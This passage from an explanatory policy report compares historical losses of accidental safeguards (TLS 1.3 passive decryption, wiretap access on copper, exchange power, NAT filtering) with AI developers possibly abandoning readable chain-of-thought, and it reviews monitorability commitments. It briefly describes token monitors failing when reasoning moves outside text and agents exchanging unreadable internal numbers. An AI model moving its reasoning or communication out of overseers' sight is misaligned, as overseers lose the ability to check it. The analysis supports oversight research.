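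The table shows failure rates from several tests in 2017, as a share of either connections or users. The last column is for versions of TLS 1.3 that engineers had changed to look more like TLS 1.2.

| Test | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3, draft 18 | TLS 1.3, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare | 2.2% | 3.9% | |
| Chrome to Gmail | 1.7% | 7.7% | |
| Later Chrome experiment | 1.4% | | 1.2% |
| Later Firefox experiment | 1.58% | 2.9% | 1.63% |

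The last row is the best evidence, because every browser in the experiment tried all three versions. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) reports results from about 160,000 Firefox users. Each browser tried each version five times, in random order, and Rescorla counted a version as failing only if all five attempts failed. The undisguised version failed for an extra 1.3 percent of users, while the difference between TLS 1.2 and the disguised version was small enough to be chance.

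An extra 1.3 percent would be 1.3 million people for a browser with 100 million users, and most of them would blame the browser. Browsers could have retried failed connections with an older version of TLS, as they had during earlier upgrades, but that would have let attackers fake failures to force browsers onto a weaker protocol, a risk browser makers had only recently removed.

The disguise mainly restored parts of the old protocol that no longer had any function. Older versions sent the server's certificate, which proves its identity, unencrypted, and some middleboxes were built to look for it. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so the designers made each new connection look like the resumption of an earlier one, which had never required a certificate. They did this by filling the old "session_id" field with a meaningless value. Rescorla had described such changes to the working group as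 "basically superficial", since they left the cryptography unchanged.

Some equipment still failed. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, traced one problem to Canon printers whose software used extension number 40 for an experimental feature. Drafts of TLS 1.3 used the same number for Diffie-Hellman values. The final standard uses 51 instead, partly because of these printers.

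Installed equipment delayed TLS 1.3 by roughly a year and kept it looking like TLS 1.2, but did not preserve passive decryption. Middleboxes checked for the old fields, which the designers could include without bringing back RSA key exchange. Software built for language models could likewise preserve the token format without keeping the reasoning readable.

Adoption was fast once the disguise worked. Cloudflare reported that TLS 1.3's share of connections to its sites rose from 0.06 percent in December 2017 to between 5 and 6 percent by May 2018, after Chrome and Firefox turned it on by default. Facebook, which controlled both its apps and its servers, was using TLS 1.3 for more than half of its internet traffic by August 2018. The protocol has since become the normal choice on the public web.

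Browser makers now also try to stop equipment from locking in details of the protocol again. With a technique called GREASE, browsers insert random unknown values where servers should tolerate them, so a faulty server fails at once and its maker has to fix it.

### What firms did instead

Many companies kept using TLS 1.2 with RSA on their own servers. Their old monitoring still worked, but they missed TLS 1.3's speed and security improvements and relied on software that would become increasingly out of date.

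The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a meeting about the problem in 2018 and later recruited security vendors, JPMorgan Chase and U.S. Bank to build alternatives. The alternatives could not change the TLS 1.3 standard. The project demonstrated three methods.

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded-lifetime keys | The server reuses its Diffie-Hellman number for a limited period, and the monitor gets a copy | A thief who gets the number can read all traffic from that period |
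| Exported session keys | The monitor gets a separate key for every connection | The company has to deliver and store a huge number of keys |
| Break and inspect | A device in the path decrypts the traffic, reads it and encrypts it again | It adds delay, cost and another thing that can fail |

On a busy network, the first two differ greatly in how many keys a company has to handle. A company with 5,000 new connections a second has 432 million a day (5,000 × 86,400). If it exports every session key, at an assumed 200 bytes each, it has to move and protect about 86 GB of keys a day, and deliver each one almost immediately for live monitoring. If each of its 2,000 servers instead switches to a new Diffie-Hellman number once a day, it has to distribute only 2,000 numbers a day.

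Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage from a theft. At the same rate, stealing an RSA key that all the servers had shared for two years would expose about 315 billion connections, while stealing one day's numbers would expose 432 million, provided the company deletes old ones. Souppaya and colleagues call this "tunable, time-bounded forward secrecy".

The first method is very close to the proposal the IETF had declined to adopt, and Housley helped write both the 2017 draft and the NIST guide. Although the working group could refuse to endorse reused keys, it could not easily stop a company from reusing them on its own servers. Firms could therefore still decrypt traffic passively, but they had to set this up deliberately, with new software, key storage and staff to manage it.

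This approach still has critics. In response to NIST's 2024 draft, John Preuß Mattsson argued that companies should monitor traffic on the machines at each end of a connection, with authentication and access to as little data as possible.

There is little evidence on the total cost. In the 2016 thread *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, one network operator reported having to "invest millions" in equipment for inspecting traffic. Assuming that each of BITS's roughly 100 members had to spend $5 million on a replacement, the total would be about $500 million. NIST considered the more drastic alternatives, such as redesigning a whole network, prohibitively expensive for many organisations.

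### Four years of warning and a long afterlife

About four years and five months passed between the first public call to drop RSA key exchange and the publication of TLS 1.3. The banks knew about the change for less than two of those years. Passive decryption lasted much longer inside company networks, because a firm that controls both ends of a connection can choose an older version of TLS. NIST published its final guide in September 2025, more than eleven years after the first call, partly for organisations that still hadn't switched. Staying on older versions is becoming less practical, because the new encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers come with TLS 1.3.

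The working group made the decision, and browser makers and large internet companies did much of the testing. The firms that had relied on passive decryption paid for its replacement. Much of the harm from losing passive decryption therefore belongs in E, the term in the earlier formula for harm to others that a decision-maker leaves out of its calculation. Browser makers changed TLS 1.3 when failures affected their own users, but their statistics did not include a bank's difficulty in tracing a failed payment.

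AI developers have more reason to preserve readable reasoning than the designers of TLS 1.3 had to preserve passive decryption. The designers removed passive decryption on purpose because attackers could use it too, whereas AI developers use readable reasoning themselves and would lose something by giving it up. But the banks had a public mailing list, years of published drafts and a meeting where they could object. An AI developer can change a model's architecture without announcing it, and customers may learn of the change from a news report shortly before the release, as they did with GPT-6 Astra.

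## Copper telephone lines: wiretap access and power during outages

American police could tap a telephone call at a known pair of copper wires. As the network began to lose this property, Congress passed a law in 1994 requiring phone companies to build wiretap access into their new equipment. The banks that lost passive decryption had no such law to help them. The copper wires also carried enough electricity to run a telephone during a power cut. No agency as powerful as the FBI defended this second property, and British phone companies are now removing it.

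### One pair of wires for each customer

On a traditional line, two copper wires run from a customer's home to the local telephone exchange, and normally nobody else uses them. The exchange applies about 50 volts to the pair. When the customer lifts the handset, the circuit closes and current flows. The microphone varies this current with the speaker's voice, and the telephone at the other end turns the variations back into sound.

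The earliest telephones ran on a battery in each home. From the 1890s, phone companies replaced these with one large battery at the exchange, mainly to avoid servicing so many small ones. The exchange charged its battery from the mains and often had a generator. As a side effect, telephones no longer depended on electricity in the home. *UK transition from analogue to digital landlines*, a British government page, explains that a basic corded handset keeps working in a local power cut as long as the exchange has power.

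The amount of power is tiny:

current = voltage / total resistance

power at the telephone = current² × resistance of the telephone

If the exchange equipment and several kilometres of wire have a resistance of 1,200 ohms and the telephone has 300, the current is 50 volts / 1,500 ohms, or 0.033 amps, and the telephone receives about a third of a watt. No device at the end of that line could draw more than about half a watt, and a broadband router typically needs around ten watts. A telephone that works through a router therefore can't run on power from the exchange, even if copper wires still reach the house.

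Tapping was just as simple. Both sides of the conversation travelled over the same pair of wires, so an investigator only had to find the pair for a given number and connect a listening device across it. The speakers would not notice a device with very high resistance, because it draws almost no current. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age*, a 1995 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, calls this method "simple and inexpensive".

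### How taps failed while the wires stayed in place

This method worked only if all of a suspect's calls went through one known pair, and with call forwarding they no longer had to. If a suspect forwarded calls to a cousin's telephone, the exchange redirected each call before it reached the suspect's line. A device on that line picked up nothing, even though the copper was still in the ground and in working order.

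Mobile phones, on sale in the United States from 1983, have no pair of wires to tap. Investigators had to intercept their calls at a mobile switch, the computer that directs calls to the nearest radio mast, and early switches had few connections for this purpose. Digital exchanges also made wiretapping harder, because they turn each voice into bits and send them along a shared cable, mixed with the bits of other calls. A standard American digital line carried 24 calls, so an investigator who tapped it needed the phone company's help to pick out the right one.

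In 1994 the FBI told Congress of 183 cases in which new technology had hindered police surveillance. A shortage of connections at mobile switches accounted for 54 and call forwarding for 10. That is a small number of cases for a whole country, and more equipment would have solved the most common problem, but the cases show that an accidental safeguard can fail while the infrastructure that provided it remains in use. A monitor that reads an AI model's tokens could fail in the same way if the model's reasoning happened outside the text.

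### Building the tap into the network

*The Digital Telephony Act (CALEA)*, a university course page, recounts that bills on the subject had circulated since 1992 with little support until FBI director Louis Freeh lobbied extensively for one in person. Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) in October 1994.

CALEA requires a phone company to be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the government, along with the numbers dialled, without alerting the customer. The law gave the police no new right to listen, and they still needed a court order, but a company could no longer say that its exchange equipment was unable to carry one out.

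Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for the work. Under *47 U.S.C. § 1008 Payment of Costs of Telecommunications Carriers*, the government may pay the reasonable cost of modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995. Companies generally had to pay for anything newer themselves, unless the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that compliance was not "reasonably achievable". The government's payments reduced resistance from companies that had bought their exchanges before the rule existed. Because companies paid for newer equipment themselves, wiretap access became an ordinary part of the price of a new exchange.

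Even so, the work took years. The law originally gave companies until October 1998 to comply. According to its text on the US government's govinfo site, a company complies if it meets an accepted industry standard, so much depended on what the standard contained. The industry published one in December 1997, but the FBI wanted it to include more features. The FCC moved the main deadline to June 2000 and the deadline for some of the disputed features to June 2002, more than seven years after the law passed. In December 2003 the FBI estimated that it might need another $204 million, which would bring the total to about $704 million.

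By then, calls were moving to the internet. Law enforcement agencies petitioned the FCC in March 2004. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reports that in August 2005 the FCC extended the duty to certain broadband providers and to "interconnected" internet telephone services, which can exchange calls with ordinary telephone numbers. Providers had until May 2007 to comply. The rule did not cover apps that only connected their own users to each other.

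CALEA also has a large exception for encryption. Its section on companies' duties, published on govinfo, doesn't require a carrier to decrypt a customer's communications unless the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. If two people use an app that encrypts messages on their phones, the carrier can comply in full by handing over scrambled data. FBI officials later complained that they were "going dark", but Congress left the exception in place.

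The law therefore preserved the place where police could intercept a call, but could not ensure that they would understand what they intercepted. Similarly, a rule that only required AI developers to record a model's reasoning would not ensure that anyone could understand the record.

### The security cost of required access

With the old method, a spy who wanted to listen to a hundred people had to find and reach a hundred pairs of wires. With an interception function built into an exchange, one operator can listen to all of them from a keyboard, and so can an intruder who takes control of the function. Steven Bellovin, Vint Cerf and other engineers warned in 2006 that extending CALEA to internet telephony would either create serious security risks or remove much of the flexibility that made the internet useful.

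From August 2004 to March 2005, unknown intruders used interception software in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to calls on about a hundred mobile phones, including the prime minister's. The software had come with the network's exchanges, though Vodafone had not bought the system needed to use it lawfully.

A much larger case came to light in the United States in autumn 2024. In November, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had broken into several telecoms companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. That information could be especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service because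 it might show which of its agents the FBI was watching.

CALEA can't be blamed for the whole intrusion, because the hackers had wide access to the companies' networks and could have stolen call records even if the law had never existed. Public evidence shows that they found surveillance information, but not that they got in through the wiretap access the law requires. Officials responded by advising people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted apps, which CALEA does not require carriers to decrypt.

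Wiretap access helps the police catch criminals, but it also exposes customers to spies. Its net benefit to people outside the company, E in the earlier formula, is therefore hard to estimate and may be negative. The working group behind TLS 1.3 rejected a similar trade-off partly for this reason. Power during outages did not have this drawback, but it received much less protection.

### From exchange power to a one-hour battery

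*Guidelines on the use of battery back-up to protect lifeline services* (2011), from the UK telecoms regulator Ofcom, explains why a fibre line needs a battery. Optical fibre doesn't conduct electricity, so the box that connects a telephone to it has to run on mains power from the home. If the power fails and there is no battery, nobody in the house can use the landline to call an ambulance.

In 2008 Ofcom supported four hours of battery power for fibre lines in new housing. Three years later it reduced this to one hour, because early projects had found four-hour batteries expensive, difficult to install and hard to maintain. Some companies and members of the public asked for longer, while others wanted no requirement. Ofcom argued that customers were more likely to keep a simpler system in working order.

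Ofcom narrowed the guarantee again in its 2018 guidance, *Protecting access to emergency organisations when there is a power cut*. Providers should have at least one way for customers to reach the emergency services for an hour during a power cut, and should offer it free to people who depend on their landline. The guidance is not legally binding, but it interprets a binding rule that providers must take "all necessary measures" to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services.

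The United States chose longer backup but made customers pay for it. A 2015 FCC rule required companies to offer residential customers eight hours of backup power and, from 2019, a 24-hour option as well. Verizon recommended this approach to Ofcom. The rule was set to expire on 1 September 2025.

| Arrangement | Who gets backup power | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Copper line | Anyone with a corded telephone | As long as the exchange has power |
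| Ofcom, 2008 | Fibre customers in new housing | 4 hours |
| Ofcom, 2011 | All fibre telephone customers | At least 1 hour |
| FCC, 2015 | Residential customers who choose to buy it | 8 hours, with a 24-hour option from 2019 |
| Ofcom, 2018 | Free to people who depend on their landline | At least 1 hour |

Ofcom had a reasonable argument for protecting fewer people, since most households had already given up having a telephone that worked in a power cut, probably without thinking about it. Sixty-eight percent of landline customers had only cordless telephones, whose base units need mains power. About 70 percent of emergency calls came from mobile phones. Roughly 2 million adults had a landline and no mobile, but half of the customers in landline-only homes used a cordless telephone. On these figures, perhaps a million adults had no mobile and a landline that would work in a power cut. For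 everyone else, the power supplied over copper lines had already become less important.

A mobile phone is a weaker substitute in that the masts may also stop working when a whole district loses power. ISPreview, a British news site about internet providers, reports Ofcom's estimate that an hour of backup at the masts where it was feasible would cost £0.9 billion to £1.8 billion. Ofcom decided that requiring this would not be proportionate. Verizon had pointed out a similar problem with fixed lines, since an hour of power in the home is little use if the street cabinet has failed. The old exchange powered everything from the handset to the switch, while a home battery powers only the equipment in the home.

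### Telecare alarms and the UK switch-off

In November 2017 the British telecoms industry announced that it would retire the analogue telephone network by the end of 2025. The government stressed that this was the industry's decision, not a public programme. The companies had good reason to replace the network because manufacturers had stopped making spare parts. DSIT, the government department responsible for telecoms, told a parliamentary committee that engineers were keeping old networks running with parts from retired equipment.

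About 2 million people in Britain use telecare alarms, according to the government announcement *Telecare users and their loved ones across the UK urged to speak*. An elderly or disabled person presses a button, often on a pendant, and a unit in the home calls a monitoring centre. Many of these units were built for analogue lines and do not work reliably on digital ones. Phone companies generally did not know which customers had them. Like the makers of the banks' monitoring equipment, telecare suppliers had built a service that relied on features of a network they did not control.

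The consumer organisation Which? reports that two people died in June and November 2023 when their telecare devices failed after the switch. It is uncertain whether the failures caused the deaths. Digital Health's *Digital Switchover paused after personal alarms failed* (2024) reports that the government had no information on whether they were a significant factor. Both people were customers of Virgin Media O2, which said it had not supplied the devices and had no reason to believe that disconnection had played any role, according to Comms Business' *Details emerge on incidents that halted digital switchover*. Both had other health conditions.

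Soon after the second death, in December 2023, the government asked phone companies to stop moving customers without their consent, and the companies signed a charter on protecting vulnerable households (*BT and other UK telcos asked to stop forceful digital phoneline switchover*, 2023). The industry later postponed the switch-off to January 2027, a delay that Suffolk County Council's *The digital switchover* attributes to concerns about support for vulnerable people.

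The largest penalty came two years later, when Ofcom (2025) fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for failures between August 2022 and December 2023. The company had not properly recorded which customers used telecare. It had also disconnected telecare customers who did not respond to its messages, despite knowing the risks, which put thousands of people in direct danger. The fine would have been £34 million without a 30 percent discount for admitting liability and settling. Virgin Media later identified and contacted 42,991 telecare customers, so the fine comes to about £550 per customer, probably far more than the cost of sending an engineer. A penalty of this size shifts part of E into the company's own calculation, though only after the harm has occurred.

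Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media's compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023) initially also covered the duty to provide uninterrupted access to emergency services, the rule that had replaced exchange power. Ofcom prioritized the rules on vulnerable customers and fined Virgin Media for breaking the company's own policies. It made no finding on emergency access, so the case did not test that duty.

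Companies have since promised more than Ofcom's guidance asks for. In *Telecoms Modernisation* (2026), a checklist from March, they promise to contact customers well before moving them without their agreement, and to search for lines that have called alarm centres. They also promise that any backup they supply to customers who need support will last longer than an hour. But mistakes continued. Jackson (2026) reports in *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users during digital phone* that Ofcom raised concerns in February about a BT calling campaign in which staff could misidentify telecare users. Ofcom closed the case in September after BT agreed to better checks and training.

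By the end of November 2026, the industry had moved more than 96 percent of 35.2 million lines off the analogue network, according to a minister's letter reproduced in Jackson's *Telecoms Minister urges UK providers to complete analogue phone switch-off safely* (2026). The minister warned that the people using the remaining lines, up to 1.4 million, may include some of the most vulnerable customers. Openreach, the BT company that runs most of the network, is due to finish by 31 January 2027, and Virgin Media O2 and the smaller provider KCOM later that year. Jackson's *Openreach warn UK emergency services and public sector at risk* (2026) reports that some emergency services and public bodies were still using old lines two months before the January deadline.

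### How long each property lasted

| | Tapping at the wires, United States | Power from the exchange, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| First major rival without the property | Mobile service, 1983 | Telephone service over broadband, about 2004 |
| Time until a law or switch-off | 11 years, to the 1994 law | About 23 years, to the planned 2027 switch-off |
| What replaced it | A legal duty, still in force after 32 years | A battery or other backup, free only to people at risk |

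The starting dates are debatable, since call forwarding is older than mobile service and cordless telephones are older than broadband. But with any reasonable choice of dates, power from the exchange lasted longer without help, while wiretap access has lasted longer overall because Congress had it rebuilt.

Political influence explains much of the difference. The FBI had a director who could lobby Congress in person, while telecare users had charities, councils and a regulator that also wanted to encourage investment in fibre. How often people used each property probably mattered too. Detectives noticed as soon as a tap produced nothing, and the FBI could list such cases. A household might not discover that its new telephone needed mains power until the first long power cut, perhaps years after the switch. Readable AI reasoning resembles wiretap access in this respect, at least inside the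 laboratories, where engineers use it every day.

The copper network did little to preserve wiretap access, which began to fail while almost every pair of wires was still in use. It does explain much of why exchanges kept powering phones for so long. Suppose a copper line costs £60 a year to run, while a fibre line costs £30 a year to run plus the equivalent of £50 a year to build. A phone company that only sells calls keeps the copper, because fibre would cost it £80 a year.

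If the company builds the fibre line anyway to sell broadband, it pays the £50 and most of the running cost whether or not the fibre carries calls. Carrying calls over the fibre might then add only £5 a year, while keeping the copper for calls still costs £60. These figures are invented, but they show how investment in a second network can weaken the case for keeping the first. An AI company that has already adapted its servers to looped models is in a similar position, because the next looped model needs little new software.

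By 2023 the phone companies wanted to retire the copper, and a shortage of spare parts made it more expensive to maintain each year. They still postponed the switch-off a final time, by 13 months. Unlike the earlier delays, this one was because of the alarms connected to the network and the people who depended on them.

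## IPv4 address sharing as an unplanned firewall

Nobody can set a date for retiring IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in general use since the 1980s, as British phone companies could for the analogue network. Its successor, IPv6, dates from the 1990s, but most networks still depend on IPv4. Because IPv4 has too few addresses, the devices in a home share one, and this sharing happens to stop strangers from connecting to them. Lock-in has kept IPv4 in use for decades, but address sharing has protected homes less well than that long use suggests.

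### How a home shares one address

An IPv4 address is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. In 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and engineers expected one important class of addresses to run out in 1994, according to *The IPv6 transition* (2024) by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. In 1994 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) settled on a successor with 128-bit addresses. That same year, engineers described another answer to the shortage, network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one address (Bortzmeyer, *RFC 2993 : Architectural Implications of NAT*, 2013).

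Suppose a home has the public address 203.0.113.7. Its router gives the laptop the private address 192.168.1.10 and the printer 192.168.1.20. Millions of homes reuse these private addresses, so the wider internet can't deliver anything to them. When the laptop requests a web page, it includes a port number, say 51000, to show which program should get the reply. The router replaces the laptop's address and port with its own and records the change:

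203.0.113.7, port 40001 ↔ 192.168.1.10, port 51000

The website replies to port 40001, and the router looks up the entry and passes the page to the laptop. A stranger looking for unprotected printers then sends a message to 203.0.113.7 at port 631, which printers commonly use. The router has no entry for that port, so it has no way to match the message to a device and drops it. The printer is safe from the stranger even though nobody decided to protect it. An owner who wants to allow connections from outside, for example to watch a webcam from elsewhere, has to add a permanent entry.

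APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) estimates that 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion IPv4 addresses, or ten devices per address. Sharing works because phones and laptops mostly start connections, while servers receive them.

### Why IPv6 spread slowly

Huston (2025), APNIC's chief scientist, recalls in *What's going on with IPv6?* that in the early 1990s nobody imagined the move to IPv6 would take more than five years. The IETF published the first complete specification in December 1998. But a device that has only IPv4 can't talk directly to one that has only IPv6, so a network that adopted IPv6 had to keep running IPv4 as well. IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, and its main benefit was avoiding a future shortage of addresses.

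Software makers, device makers and network operators therefore waited for one another. Early tools for sending IPv6 traffic across IPv4 networks made matters worse. One failed in 20 to 30 percent of attempts and another in about 40 percent. APNIC notes that IPv6 itself got some of the blame for these failures.

NAT had none of these problems. Any network could install it alone and benefit at once. Developers adapted their software to it, and services that couldn't work behind NAT fell out of use. Addresses also became cheaper. They sold for $30 to $40 each in 2024, and CircleID's *The Internet's Address Crisis* reports an average of $22 in late 2025, which is $2.20 per device when ten devices share an address.

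An invented example separates the effect of networks waiting for each other from the effect of NAT. A hundred networks would each pay 10 to adopt IPv6 and save 30 once they could switch IPv4 off, which none can do until all the others have moved. The first to move would pay 10 and save nothing for years, so they all wait. A single owner of all hundred networks would switch, spending 1,000 to save 3,000. But if NAT relieved the address shortage so well that a full switch saved each network only 8, the owner would save only 800 in total and would stay with IPv4.

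IPv6 adoption picked up after the central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. Around the same time, 4G allowed mobile operators to run both protocols at no extra cost. By APNIC's measurements, the share of internet users with working IPv6 rose from 0.5 percent in 2012 to 17.4 percent at the start of 2018. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the share at 42 percent in April 2026, an average rise of about three percentage points a year since 2018. At that pace, everyone would have IPv6 in late 2045. APNIC got the same date in 2024 by extending its trend line.

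Google's figure is higher than APNIC's. IPv6 users first made up more than half of Google's visitors on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 percent (Ford 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). APNIC weights its results by the number of internet users in each country, which probably explains most of the difference.

IPv6 adoption varies widely by country. Ford gives 73 percent for France, 72 for India and 65 for Saudi Arabia, but 17 for Italy, 10 for Spain and 4 for Egypt. Brazil has reached 60 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*. In the United States, the share hardly changed between mid-2019 and 2024. Users who have IPv6 also may not use it for all their traffic. Writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 宫 (2026) reports in *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* that 77 percent of China's internet users had active IPv6 at the end of 2025, but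 that it carried only 34.55 percent of the country's traffic in June 2026.

Some of the fastest changes came from companies with no old network to protect. The Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio built its network around IPv6. In Tuvalu, CircleID reports, the satellite provider Starlink took 88 percent of the market with an IPv6-only network, and the country switched "almost overnight". Established operators are in less of a hurry, and those interviewed for RIPE NCC's *The State of IPv4 and the Evolving Transfer Landscape* expected IPv4 to remain the main protocol for another decade or two.

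### Whether NAT was ever a safeguard

Many network engineers disliked NAT because it broke the principle that any device on the internet can reach any other. *Architectural Implications of NAT* (Hain, 2000; IETF RFC 2993) set out NAT's consequences and urged caution, but Bortzmeyer says this advice went unheeded. The IETF long resisted writing standards for NAT, partly because some participants didn't want to make it respectable.

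Van de Velde (2007) called NAT's security benefits a "perception" in *Local Network Protection for IPv6* (RFC 4864) and argued that IPv6 could provide the same or more without translating addresses. In the mailing-list post *RFC4864*, Massar (2007) recommended the document to all the "NAT is soo secure I need to NAT" people. The technical point is sound because the protection in the example above comes from the router's record of who started each conversation, which a router can keep without sharing an address.

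A more serious objection is that NAT encourages carelessness. Drawing on Hain's document, Woodyatt (2011) warns in *Recommended Simple Security Capabilities in Customer Premises Equipment* (RFC 6092) that such filtering creates "the illusion of a security barrier". It doesn't stop someone in the house from downloading a malicious program, because that connection starts on the inside. If manufacturers assume that every attack comes from outside, they may leave their devices undefended against an infected device on the same network.

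For years neither side had large-scale measurements of what happens in homes without NAT, until Rye, Levin and Beverly (2025) supplied them in *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?*. With IPv6, each device usually has its own public address, which a stranger can reach unless a firewall blocks the connection. A single home network typically has 2⁶⁴ addresses, and trying them all at 10,000 a second would take about 58 million years. But many routers hand out addresses ending in low numbers such as 1 and 2, and devices often accept one even if they have already chosen a random address. Rye and colleagues therefore tried only the ten lowest addresses, plus one random address as a check, in each of 2.25 billion blocks of the size that many providers give a home. At 10,000 probes a second, that takes about four weeks.

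Answers came from 14.9 million addresses inside homes. This figure overstates the exposure, because in 65 percent of the cases where distances could be compared, the answer seemed to come from the router itself. Answers from devices that are clearly not routers are better evidence of exposure.

| Device | Found over IPv6 | Found over IPv4 |
|---|---|---|
| HP printers | 45,129 | 4,130 |
| Dahua security cameras | 4,659 | None |
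| Apple devices with wireless syncing | 1,749 | 850 |

The IPv6 scan covered a small fraction of the possible addresses, yet it found eleven times as many printers as scans of the whole IPv4 internet did. NAT had evidently been blocking connections from outside the home. But the 45,129 it found must be a small share of HP's printers in homes with IPv6, so most of the rest presumably had a working filter or an address that was hard to guess. An attacker also can't necessarily take over a printer that answers. Rye and colleagues know of no botnet, a network of hijacked devices, that has spread between homes over IPv6.

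The critics were also partly right. Of the addresses inside homes that responded, 18.7 percent offered at least one of the services tested, such as file sharing or printing, compared with 4.7 percent of the routers' outward-facing addresses. Rye and colleagues suggest that, after decades of NAT, home devices treat every connection as coming from inside the house. NAT protected these devices but probably also made them more dangerous to expose. An AI laboratory that relied on readable reasoning and put off building other defences could end up in a similar position.

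IPv4's long life did not prevent the loss of NAT's protection. Most homes that get IPv6 keep IPv4 too, so a stranger whom NAT blocks on IPv4 can try to connect over IPv6. Customers seldom notice when their provider turns IPv6 on, and they can lose the protection that day even while using IPv4 as much as before.

### Rebuilding the filter on purpose

Woodyatt's document recommends that home routers let a message in only if a device inside started the exchange or the owner has allowed it. NAT had this effect by accident, and the document recommends making it deliberate. The router needs much the same table as it did for NAT but doesn't have to translate addresses.

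Such a filter can also block useful connections, for example when two people's computers try to reach each other directly. Bortzmeyer (2011) explains in *RFC 6092 : Recommended Simple Security Capabilities in Customer Premises Equipment* that the working group issued only recommendations because it had so much trouble agreeing. A manufacturer can ignore them and still claim to follow the IPv6 standards. The document requires an easy way to turn the filter off and even allows manufacturers to ship routers with it off. Woodyatt expects most owners never to change the factory settings, so the manufacturer's choice would remain in place in most homes.

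There is no good figure for how many routers filter by default. Olson, Wampler and Keller (2023), in *Doomed to Repeat with IPv6?*, describe "an environment defined by ambiguity", in which manufacturers choose between open and closed designs. They tested ten routers in a laboratory, and according to Rye and colleagues, most had no firewall on by default. Ten models are too few to estimate the worldwide share. Rye and colleagues conclude that millions of routers in use leave the firewall off, but a router that answers on its own inner address may still block traffic to a printer behind it.

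About 57 percent of the exposed printers were on the networks of three companies: STC in Saudi Arabia, V.tal in Brazil, and RCS & RDS in Romania. More than 42 percent of the address blocks from which the scan began were in Japan and the United States, but none of the five networks with the largest numbers of exposed printers were. HP's market share might explain Japan's absence, but it is unlikely to explain that of the United States. The equipment and settings that a provider chooses seem to matter a great deal. This makes the problem easier to fix, because a provider can require a working firewall in the routers it supplies, which protects customers who never open the settings page.

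### What an AI developer has in common with an IPv4 network

IPv4 lasted because thousands of independent networks would have had to switch to IPv6, each had little to gain from switching before the others, and NAT was an easy way to patch the old system.

An AI developer that runs its own models on its own servers doesn't have to coordinate with independent owners, so it can replace the model and the software together, as Google did with Translate. Even on the internet, large owners have moved quickly. More than half of the website hosts in one survey now offer IPv6, which CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes largely to decisions by major hosting and cloud companies. Businesses that run open models on shared software look more like IPv4 networks, but the maintainers of that software now often support a new model design on the day it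 is released.

A developer can also switch to a looped model without waiting for anyone else. If the model answers questions better or more cheaply, the developer benefits from the first customer, who still sends and receives ordinary text. Messages between different companies' AI agents may be an exception. An agent that sent its internal numbers instead of words would be useless to a partner whose model couldn't interpret them, so neither company would gain by changing alone. Agents from different companies could therefore keep using text for as long as IPv4 has lasted. That text would show what the agents told each other, but not necessarily how they reasoned.

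The condition that comes closest to holding is the availability of an easy patch for the existing design. Developers can improve an ordinary model by letting it write longer chains of thought, and speculative decoding speeds up the extra writing. For several years this may have reduced the appeal of other designs, much as NAT reduced the appeal of IPv6. But IPv6 had little left to offer once NAT had relieved the address shortage, whereas a model can benefit from both longer chains of thought and extra loops through its layers. The looped model Loopie already combines them.

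## Commitments, disclosure and substitutes for readable reasoning

No standoff like the one that preserved IPv4 stops AI developers from abandoning readable reasoning, so researchers, companies and policy groups are trying to protect it deliberately. Since 2025 they have produced recommendations, statements of intent and plans for outside checks, but no leading developer appears to have made a firm public promise to keep its models' reasoning readable.

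### What developers have promised

Korbak and colleagues, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, advised developers in 2025 to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them in decisions, but this advice did not bind their employers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, comes closer to speaking for the companies. Its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice". It also recommends that they prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers as from its written reasoning.

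Both norms apply only "all else equal", and the brief says other considerations may override them. A developer could choose a deeper design for its performance and still claim to have followed the brief. The report that OpenAI had looped Astra's layers came out about seven months after the brief.

OpenAI has mostly committed to measurement. According to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, the company announced that from GPT-5.4 onwards it would track how well its models can control their reasoning. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the company's monitorability test data for others to use. In the November post that predicted monitoring would get harder, OpenAI also called monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, its evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. Its most specific statement is still in Astra's system card, which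 rules out a further fall beyond an unstated limit.

The other two companies have conditionally offered access. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that Google DeepMind may show outsiders raw reasoning if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic would "generally seek" to share details of an architecture with outside evaluators if those details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it worries about leaks. In both cases the developer decides whether the condition is met.

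The closest thing to a legal duty is in Europe. Constantin reports that companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send the reports the 2025 paper asked for to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but signatories use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The reporting duty does not appear to set a minimum level of monitorability, so a developer could accurately report a steep decline and still meet it.

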